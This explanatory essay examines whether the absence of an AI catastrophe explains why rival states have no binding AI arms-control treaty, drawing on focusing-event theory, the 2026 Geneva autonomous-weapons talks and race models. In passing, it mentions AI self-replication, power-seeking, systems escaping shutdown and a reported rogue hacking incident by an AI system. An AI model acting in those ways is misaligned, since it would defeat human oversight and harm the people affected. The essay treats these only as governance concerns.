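# Is a missing catastrophe the reason there is no binding international agreement on AI?

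## The claim and the state of AI agreements in December 2026

In arms control, states, often enemies, agree to limit the weapons they build, test, stockpile or use. Its best-known results are the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties of the twentieth century. For more than ten years, diplomats have tried to extend arms control to artificial intelligence (AI). They began with weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human control. More recently, governments and campaigners have also discussed limits on powerful general-purpose AI systems, which might help someone make a biological weapon or escape the control of the company that built them. As of early December 2026, no treaty written for AI limits what the leading military powers may do with it.

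One common explanation is that nothing terrible enough has happened yet. On this view, governments put off burdensome limits until an event frightens them, and AI has no binding treaty because it has had no such event. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came less than a year before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on most nuclear tests, and scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica about two years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Political scientists call such an event a focusing event, meaning one that is sudden, rare and harmful (or nearly so), and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The idea is common outside political science too. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked how many people would have to get hurt before governments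 did their job. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. He meant the question as a protest, but it rests on the same assumption that governments act in response to harm.

The explanation combines three statements:

1. Rival states usually agree on limits after a shock.
2. AI has had no sufficient shock.
3. With one, a binding agreement would probably have come.

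A list of treaties that followed disasters cannot settle whether rivals usually agree after a shock, because it leaves out the disasters that produced no treaty. Treaties that came without any disaster are also relevant, since they would show that a shock is not necessary.

It is easy to argue in a circle about whether AI has had a sufficient shock. If a shock counts as sufficient only when an agreement follows it, then the lack of an agreement proves that no sufficient shock has happened, and no incident could count against the claim. The test has to set beforehand how many deaths, how much publicity, and how clear a link between the harm and an AI system would be enough.

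The last statement is counterfactual, so the evidence for it can only be indirect. It depends largely on whether fear would remove today's obstacles to agreement. A person could accept that shocks have helped in the past and that AI has not had one, and still doubt that a shock would have been enough.

### Agreements, commitments and red lines

A binding agreement is a treaty or similar text that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A government usually joins by signing and later ratifying, often after a vote in parliament. The duties apply once the state has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. A binding treaty can still be weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975 but has no inspectors.

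Most international texts on AI are voluntary commitments, meaning declarations, accords or pledges that states or companies may abandon without breaking the law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said that they would identify levels of risk that advanced systems must not cross without safeguards, and 20 technology organisations signed a parallel set of promises. The latest such text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a French campaign group criticised it for lacking means of enforcement.

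An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an international agreement would prohibit outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, explains the difference between uses and behaviours, which affects what a treaty would have to contain. A ban on a use restricts what people may do with AI, such as a police force running AI surveillance of public spaces, even if the software is capable of it. If the ban is on a behaviour, the system itself must be designed to comply. A model would have to refuse to help with a biological weapon, whoever asks and however cleverly, and its developer would have to show this before release.

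Bans on behaviour are much harder to write and to check. The essay contrasts self-replication with "power-seeking". Self-replication, where a system copies or improves itself without human approval, involves identifiable actions, so a test for it is conceivable. Power-seeking is far vaguer, since a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is also, in a sense, gaining power. The essay concedes that even with a perfect definition, the developers of today's large language models could probably not prove that their systems will comply. The claim about a missing catastrophe is open to doubt here, because a disaster could bring money and attention to the problem but would not by itself produce the test that a treaty needs.

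### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

The most prominent request for an agreement of this kind is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. In a few paragraphs, it asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It launched on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. More than 300 have now signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

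The organisers left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats but offered examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. They think any eventual treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify that the parties comply, and an independent body to oversee it.

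The organisers' plan for the end of 2026 was either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers from willing countries launched negotiations on a treaty. The treaty itself would have come later. Governments are behind even on this smaller goal. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society helped to issue on 24 September, recalled the end-of-2026 target and still urged governments to open negotiations. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was asking countries for AI safeguards within a year, or by late 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

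When CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, announced the campaign, he said it aimed to prevent large and possibly irreversible harm rather than react after a major incident (reprinted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The organisers cite earlier agreements as proof that states can do this, and some of their examples are strong. States negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a body that has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

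Other items on the list are weaker evidence. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding. The treaties banning landmines (1997) and nuclear weapons (2017) are binding, but the largest military powers refused to join them, as the organisers note. Those treaties are encouraging for anyone who wants a coalition of medium-sized countries to write new law, but they have little bearing on whether rivals will restrain themselves, which is what the missing-catastrophe explanation is about. A red-lines treaty among willing countries would be a success for the campaign but would not test that explanation.

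### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join commit to keeping AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe may also join, and the United States and Israel signed on the first day.

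The convention is far from an arms control treaty. Under Article 3, members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. On prohibitions, it only obliges each member to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, although *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* credits it with a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

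Still, the convention is a binding AI treaty that governments wrote without a catastrophe to push them. They managed it by leaving out national defence, where they compete most dangerously. The question is therefore the narrower one of why no binding agreement restrains rival powers in military and other high-risk uses of AI.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have come closest to that kind of agreement in talks on autonomous weapons, which have been on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, of which there are five so far. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

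The CCW's members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that it launch negotiations on rules for these weapons. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, also put the number at around 100, and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The United States and Israel had both signed the Council of Europe's convention, which has an exemption for defence, on the day it opened for signature.

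*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he follows the wording almost hour by hour. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. It then became a protocol again, and later an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.

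At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference therefore ended with an agreement to draw up an instrument by 2028, by consensus, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. The headline on Løvold's article blames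 Russia and the United States equally, but his account of the last night is mostly about Russia, and he says the Americans helped to weaken the text at earlier stages.

This failure only partly fits the claim that AI lacks its catastrophe. The delegates had evidence of danger. Farge describes growing alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But that harm has been scattered across several wars, and no single attack in which a machine chose its victims has become known around the world. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some instances but are not widely deployed.

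A defender of the claim can say that such an attack might have changed Russia's position. A sceptic can reply that the visible obstacles were a veto and the interests of countries that make these weapons, and that a massacre would remove neither and might even make the weapons look more useful. The Geneva record fits both readings. Some observers and former officers now want states to negotiate outside the CCW, where no single country could block a treaty, although Russia and the United States could stay out of it.

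### What "slow" means, and three positions

Progress is slow compared with the dates that Guterres and the red-lines campaign set, and with the technology itself, which Brazil's ambassador in Geneva, Frederico Meyer, said was moving faster than diplomacy. It is not unusually slow for arms control, since formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention alone took from 1980 to 1992. The comparison with the technology matters most, because rules are much harder to apply once armies and companies depend on a system.

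There are three main views on the role of a catastrophe in reaching a binding agreement on AI. According to the missing-catastrophe view, rival states have no such agreement mainly because no shock has been large enough, and a large enough one would probably produce it. People who stress preparation reply that a shock only opens a short opportunity, and that the result depends on whether somebody already has a workable text, a way to verify compliance and the support of enough governments. Segerie takes the preventive view that states can and should agree on limits before any disaster, because an AI catastrophe might be impossible to recover from.

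## How a sudden event is thought to change policy, and why treaties are harder

All three views assume something about how governments respond to a shock. Most research on this concerns domestic politics, especially in the United States, where a single legislature can pass a law soon after a disaster. A treaty needs several governments to agree, so the findings apply only partly.

### What counts as a focusing event

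The American political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the term "focusing event" its strict meaning. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), set five criteria:

1. The event is sudden, so companies and officials who would rather avoid the subject have no time to prepare.
2. It is rare. Road accidents kill far more Americans than earthquakes do, but they happen every day, and hardly any single crash changes what Congress discusses.
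3. It does harm, or it reveals that greater harm is possible. A near miss, which could have caused great harm but did not, can therefore qualify.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or on people with a shared interest, such as the fishermen along one coast.
5. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

News that reaches everyone at once weakens whoever normally controls an issue. An industry that learns of a danger months before the public can settle the matter quietly with its regulator. It loses that chance when an accident makes the evening news, and its critics get a hearing they could not have won on their own.

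Birkland spoke of "potential" focusing events because nobody knows beforehand whether one will change the agenda. His definition does not depend on an event's effect, so an earthquake can meet every criterion and still leave Congress indifferent.

He examined hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He measured news attention by counting coverage in the *New York Times*. For Congress, he used testimony at committee hearings, coding who the witnesses were and what they argued. This let him see whether attention rose after an event, whether more destructive events drew more attention, and whether the arguments changed.

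Disasters often drew attention, but what followed varied with who was ready to use it. Earthquakes and hurricanes both wreck buildings and leave thousands homeless, but only after earthquakes did seismologists and engineers bring Congress a shared plan for research and safer construction. In 1977 Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. No comparable group of experts pressed for hurricane policy, and hearings on hurricanes dealt mostly with relief for victims.

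Environmental groups were already organised against oil spills and had wanted stricter rules for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over liability for spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Opponents of nuclear power and the industry were also both well organised when a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. Very little radiation escaped. Opponents took the accident as proof of the danger, and the industry replied that the safety systems had worked.

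Advocates matter because somebody has to explain to legislators why the damage happened and which rule would have prevented it, and has to keep coming back after the reporters have left. Without them, a government tends to pay for repairs and leave the rules unchanged.

These findings are limited because Birkland mainly measured attention, and an issue can get a hearing without leading to a law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise treats reaching the agenda and becoming policy as separate questions. The results also may not generalize, since *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later survey of the research, stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

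In a conference paper, Birkland (2019) challenged his own earlier suggestion that an event with a definite time and place leaves less room for argument about its causes and remedies. People can agree on when and where a reactor failed and still disagree about whether the design, the operators or the regulator was at fault, and so about what to change. Attribution, or publicly establishing who or what caused an event, is therefore a separate step that may fail even after a spectacular disaster.

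### Kingdon's three streams

Birkland built on John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which treated focusing events as one part of a larger theory. Kingdon had interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport to find out why an idea that had made no progress for years would suddenly become law.

He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often long before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

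A policy window is a period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that a large change can pass. These windows are often brief, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis's survey of current work on the theory. A focusing event mainly increases recognition of the problem. It may also shift the public mood, but it cannot produce a detailed proposal within a few weeks.

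Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that people may have to prepare solutions before policymakers are interested, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They write that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that prepares a solution in advance and pushes it when a window opens. Kingdon found that policy entrepreneurs often had a favourite proposal and looked for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of urban public transport, for instance, presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) advises them to frame the problem persuasively rather than pile up evidence, and to have the solution ready in advance.

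Policy windows can open without a disaster. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a short guide for campaigners based on Kingdon, lists a new government and a change in the national mood among the other possible causes. Its reasons for a window closing include a key official leaving, no single proposal emerging, and people believing that somebody has fixed the problem. On that account, a voluntary commitment signed soon after a shock could make a treaty less likely if it persuaded enough people that governments had dealt with the problem.

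The theory is popular partly because it fits almost any case, and Cairney considers this flexibility both a strength and a weakness. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics. The theory is more informative when someone can identify in advance which of the three is missing.

### How attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs used the American environmental movement to illustrate what he called the issue-attention cycle. It begins with a problem that worries experts and few others. An alarming event then brings it to the attention of the public, who become eager to solve it and confident that they can. Next, people discover what the solution will cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as they become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored. The issue ends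 up in what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called a "twilight realm of lesser attention", where interest occasionally revives.

Downs saw some use in the excitement, because agencies and programmes created during it tend to survive. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on the organisation of the US government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. A single government can act that fast because it needs nobody else's consent to reorganise itself.

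Public support for a cause can last after attention to it fades. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of American opinion polls. People had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems, but they still supported environmental protection. Support without much attention may be enough to keep a law in force, but it is less likely to make a president spend months persuading a rival power to accept limits.

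### Several governments at once

For a treaty, Kingdon's three streams have to meet in several capitals, and the windows have to overlap. In an invented example, a treaty would be worthless without three particular states, and each is willing to accept real limits in 30% of years. If their willingness is independent, all three are willing in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of years, or about one year in 37, whereas a single state could pass its own law in 30% of years.

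A shared shock can raise the chance that all three states are willing in the same year, even if no state becomes more willing on average. If a shock comes in one year out of five and each state then has an 80% chance of being willing, that chance must be 17.5% in other years to keep the state's average at 30%, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.3. If the states still decide separately within any given year, all three are willing in 51.2% of shock years (0.8³) and about 0.5% of other years (0.175³). Over all years that comes to 10.7%, roughly four times the original 2.7% (0.3³).

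The whole increase comes from the governments' favourable years now tending to coincide. If they always coincided, the figure would be 30%. It could rise further only if the states became more willing overall.

A shock that frightens only some of the states helps much less. Suppose two states each have an 80% chance of being willing, but the third sees a military opportunity and its chance drops to 5%. The chance that all three are willing that year is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 3.2%, barely higher than in an ordinary year in the first calculation. Delay lowers the chance nearly as much. If the shock leaves all three at 80%, but each falls to 60% a year later and 40% the year after, the chance that all three are willing falls from 51.2% to 21.6% and then to 6.4%.

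Real governments do not decide independently, and better relations between rivals can lead them to agree without any disaster. The prospects for a treaty also depend on which states it needs. Under a consensus rule like the one in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it needs every member. Outside such a forum, it needs only the smallest group of states that would gain from cooperating even if the rest stayed out. *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a survey of research on international cooperation by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), includes this point and credits it to the political scientist Russell Hardin. A few large economies may be enough for many environmental or trade rules, but limits on weapons are of little use to a great power if its main rival is outside the group.

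Even an obvious common danger does not guarantee that countries will cooperate. Blondin, Boin and Ekengren observe in *Cooperation in the Face of Transboundary Crisis* that epidemics, cyberattacks and terrorism make cooperation look increasingly necessary, but that it still does not always happen, even inside the European Union. Military rivals have far fewer common institutions and much less practice in bargaining with one another than EU members do.

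### Negotiation and ratification

Negotiations often take longer than a cycle of public attention. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) note that it is not uncommon for two decades or more to pass between an issue's arrival on the international agenda and an agreement. Their examples include Antarctica and the protection of the northern fur seal. They divide the process into getting an issue onto the agenda, agreeing on the rules, and putting the agreement into practice. A disaster at the start of this process may have lost its influence by the time diplomats are arguing over inspections, but much less negotiation remains if a draft already exists when the disaster happens.

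Governments sometimes reach agreements quickly. They adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in the Soviet Union. The conventions covered warning other countries of an accident and helping them after one. They did not require any country to give up reactors, let alone weapons.

Most important treaties also need approval at home after they are signed. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described treaty-making as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one level, and at the other with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose consent the deal requires. Putnam's central term is the win-set, the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary support in a given country. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

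A shock can enlarge a government's win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home. People there compare a proposed treaty with having no treaty, and after a frightening event having none looks worse, so they will accept terms they would have rejected before. As the fear fades, the win-set may shrink again, perhaps after the negotiators have signed. A government that meant to keep its word then cannot get the deal approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. This is a serious risk in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Clinton signed a ban on all nuclear test explosions in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

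Domestic division can also make agreement easier. Putnam's opening example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, he argues, some officials already wanted the policy but were losing the argument at home, and pressure from abroad helped them win it. A disaster could work the same way if it strengthened officials who already favoured restraint, but it could equally strengthen those who want to build more weapons.

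### Young's hypothesis about crises

In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young asked why states manage to set up common rules for some cross-border problems but fail with others that look similar. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, one of his hypotheses was that shocks or crises from outside the talks make success more likely.

In Young's account, negotiators can either haggle over shares of a known benefit or look for arrangements that leave everyone better off. Finding such arrangements is easier when states are unsure how a rule will affect them in twenty years, because each then has a reason to prefer rules it could accept whatever its position turns out to be. Talks still get stuck when delegations go back to haggling. Young suggested that a crisis helps break the deadlock by turning their attention to what they have in common.

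Young did not think a crisis would be enough. He also expected talks to need an outcome that every party considers fair, a solution simple enough to agree on, a way to discourage cheating, and effective leadership. Nor did he assume that a crisis always helps. In a footnote he discussed one that helped to end a treaty protecting the northern fur seal. The seal's numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, and many American animal rights campaigners concluded that the treaty was inadequate. By a widely held account, this is why the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending it.

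Young and Gail Osherenko later led a project that tested these and several other hypotheses on six environmental and resource issues in the Arctic. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, the project found evidence against only two of the hypotheses, in one case each. This supports the claim about crises, but only weakly. Five of the six issues ended in an agreement, so there was only one failure to examine, over Arctic haze, a form of air pollution. And since the hypothesis is only that a crisis raises the odds of an agreement, one failure after a crisis would hardly count against it.

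Rowlands's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *International Regime Formation*, makes a more revealing comparison, between ozone depletion and global warming. By the end of 1991 governments had agreed on rules to protect the ozone layer but had none for global warming. Rowlands concluded that an agreement needed scientific consensus, tolerable costs at home and terms that rich and poor countries both found fair. Aroused public opinion, political entrepreneurs, pressure groups and a stable international system could each speed up an agreement, but none was necessary. If he is right, public alarm affects when states agree more than whether they do. His list has something in common with the five conditions that later writers on AI drew from past warning shots, meaning events short of global catastrophe that make extreme risks believable.

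Both studies concern the environment, and it is doubtful how far they apply to weapons. Young thought that environmental rules do not differ fundamentally from other international rules, but research that Hasenclever and colleagues summarise gives reason to disagree. States tend to judge some goods, such as income from trade, by how much they themselves receive, but they judge military power by comparison with their rivals, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Data on East-West conflicts during the Cold War supported the expectation that disputes over goods judged by comparison are harder to settle by agreement.

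The same survey describes strategic situations that a shock could affect differently. In one, two states would both prefer mutual restraint, and fail to agree only because each fears that the other will cheat or act irrationally. A near-disaster that visibly frightens both could create much of the trust they lack. In another, one state is content with things as they are and only its rival wants new rules. The contented state will cooperate only if threatened or rewarded, and a shock helps only if it makes that state discontented too. The political scientist Michael Zürn ranked agreement as most likely in the first situation and least likely in the second.

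### Four tests of causation

A treaty that follows a disaster may have been caused by it or by something else. Four tests help to tell which: whether the timing fits, what the negotiators said about their reasons, what would probably have happened without the disaster, and how often disasters have not led to a treaty.

The date when a government changed its position, for example by dropping a demand that had blocked the talks, is more useful for judging a disaster's effect than the date of signature, because treaties take so long to conclude. The claim that the disaster led to the treaty is weaker if positions were already converging beforehand. A signature only weeks after the disaster is also a reason for caution, since it suggests that most of the text was already written.

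Negotiators' records can show whether they were thinking about the event and what it changed. Levy and colleagues recommend process tracing, which means reconstructing the history of each agreement step by step. Minutes, cables and diaries from the time are better evidence than memoirs, which are written by people who already know the outcome. A speech that mentions a disaster proves little, because politicians cite disasters to support things they already wanted. A private note in which a minister drops an objection because of the event is much stronger evidence.

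Such records may also reveal a different cause. The Levy survey gives the example of the 1979 Geneva convention on cross-border air pollution, which was concluded partly because the Soviet Union wanted to appear cooperative during wider talks on European security. Unrelated events can also delay a treaty. The outbreak of the First World War stopped negotiations over the Arctic islands of Svalbard for six years, and the 1920 settlement differed radically from the 1914 proposals.

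Judging whether a sudden event mattered means asking whether an agreement would have come without it, and if so, when and on what terms. Similar treaties can come about in several ways, so showing that a shock played a part does not show that it was needed. The best guide to what would have happened otherwise is usually the state of the talks just before the event. For the Chernobyl conventions, Young pointed readers to an account of the earlier legal work. The explosion does not explain where the ideas in the conventions came from, though it may explain why governments adopted them in 1986.

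The easiest mistake is to count only the treaties that were agreed. Suppose eight out of ten arms treaties followed an alarming crisis within three years. If four-fifths of all three-year periods contained such a crisis, we would expect the same result by chance. Hasenclever and colleagues complain that research on international cooperation in general has looked at too few failures. Failures are also harder to find, because a treaty that nobody negotiated has no text or signing ceremony, and few historians write about it.

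## The view that AI lacks its catastrophe

The bluntest statement of the missing-catastrophe view comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reported Russell's account of a private conversation with the head of a large AI company, whom Russell will not name. The executive saw an arms race that no company could leave, because its rivals would replace it. He thought only governments could stop the race, and he did not expect them to without a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". In his view, such a disaster was "the best we can hope for", since without regulation a much bigger one would follow. Russell gave a similar account in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's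 Note To World*, but he is the only source for both versions.

Russell does not want governments to wait for a catastrophe. He told NDTV that they should decide now how much of each kind of risk they will accept, and Fortune (2026) quoted him calling their failure to restrain the AI companies "a total dereliction of duty".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, said that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment", according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a year later he predicted one by the end of 2027. He meant an AI-powered attack that cut off electricity or brought down the financial system for a long time, but not permanently. He thought it would make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice. That exception is large because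 a treaty to restrain the leading AI powers would need the United States.

Others have picked different disasters for comparison. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some AI security experts expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Mario Herger, who studies technology trends in Silicon Valley, predicted an "AI Pearl Harbor" in 2021. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) quotes his threshold as an attack in which AI kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros. These comparisons imply very different amounts of harm, since nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident and the attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 people.

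Most of these people wanted things a government can provide without a treaty. The executive wanted regulation, Hinton wanted attention, and Herger wanted people to take safety seriously. They could therefore be right even if no international agreement ever followed. The clearest argument about international agreements comes from the London think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only when doing nothing hurts governments and companies too much for them to ignore.

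### Predicting a disaster and hoping for one

Wilkinson and colleagues say they do not consider a crisis desirable, and Hinton and Herger were giving warnings. The executive's remark is closer to a bleak hope, because he thought the likely alternative was worse.

It is easier to find people complaining that others hope for a disaster than people openly hoping for one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes supporters of AI safety who keep saying "we just have to hope for warning shots". Its author finds this awful and doubts that a disaster would win people over so easily.

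Some people expect a strong public reaction and fear it. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, as accidents had done to nuclear power. The prediction looks a little more credible when both people who want tighter rules and people who fear them make it, but both groups are reasoning from the same few nuclear accidents, so they could easily both be wrong.

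### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fact that the worst harms from AI are still abstract. Wilkinson and colleagues write that policymakers poorly understand the consequences of failing to govern AI, and Kahn and Forlini recall that officials often dismissed warnings about uncontrolled systems as hypothetical.

Restraint, by contrast, burdens powerful firms immediately. They have commercial reasons to resist inspections, limits on what their systems can do, and demands to disclose how those systems work. They also have far more money and expertise than the officials who would check them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

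Each state also fears acting alone. The United States leads in AI and can regulate its own companies, so it sees little reason to accept foreign constraints. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. Smaller countries are reluctant to risk their access to American or Chinese technology.

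On this view, a visible disaster would change all of this at once by making the harm concrete and inaction risky for politicians and firms. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crisis conditions "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". They do not think good rules follow automatically, and much of their paper is about what governments should prepare.

The fear of acting alone is the hardest obstacle for a disaster to remove. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build AI that matches human abilities, explains why alarm alone may not slow anyone down. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first of two rivals to finish gains 100 if its system is safe, and the other gains nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose an amount *D*. If either side's system has a 90% chance of being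 safe, finishing first is worth 90 − 0.1*D* on average, and finishing second is worth −0.1*D*. The difference is 90 whatever *D* is, so a warning shot that raised both sides' estimate of *D* from 200 to 600 would give neither a reason to let the other win.

Alarm can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Finishing second is now worth −0.2*D*, so the advantage of finishing first becomes 90 + 0.1*D*, which grows from 110 to 150 as *D* rises from 200 to 600.

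With the same numbers, a shock could still lead to a treaty. If both systems have a 90% chance of being safe, as before, and each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 45 − 0.1*D* to each side on average, which is 25 when *D* is 200 and −15 when *D* is 600. An agreement that neither will build the system is worth 0 to both, so they would reject it before the warning shot and prefer it afterwards. But when *D* is 600, a side that cheated and built the system alone could still expect to gain 30, so the agreement would need verification. Cheating would leave a side worse off than complying only if *D* rose above 900.

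Similarly, in the published model, a warning shot changes little unless it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. For the missing-catastrophe view to hold, a disaster would therefore have to make states willing to accept outside checks, and fear of AI alone may not do that.

### Three disasters that led to treaties

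The view's best historical evidence comes from two disasters at sea and the gas attacks of the First World War.

| Event | Treaty agreed | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | Safety-at-sea convention, January 1914 | July 1915 on paper, for a few states; a successor in 1933 |
| First large gas attack on the Western Front, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | February 1928 |
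| *Torrey Canyon* spill, March 1967 | MARPOL convention, November 1973 | October 1983, in amended form |

The *Titanic* is the strongest of the three examples. It carried about 2,200 people and had lifeboat places for 1,178. This was legal because British rules based the number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage but stopped increasing it at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size. HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* puts the deaths at more than 800 passengers and 688 crew. The sinking exposed a specific fault with an affordable remedy. Lord Mersey, the British judge who led the inquiry, later headed his country's delegation at the treaty talks.

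Thirteen countries joined those talks, which opened in London in November 1913. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, the convention required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone on board, regular inspections, radio equipment and an international patrol to look for icebergs. These binding duties closely matched what had gone wrong, and governments agreed on them within 21 months of the sinking.

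Then the First World War broke out. Only five of the thirteen countries at the conference ratified the convention, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the fighting stopped. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, an official treaty record, says the convention came into force on 1 July 1915, while Ships and Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* says the war prevented it from doing so. Either way, it did not bind most of the countries at the conference. Ships and Ports credits it with shaping national rules in Britain, France, the United States and Scandinavia, so the convention still made ships safer even though few countries ratified it.

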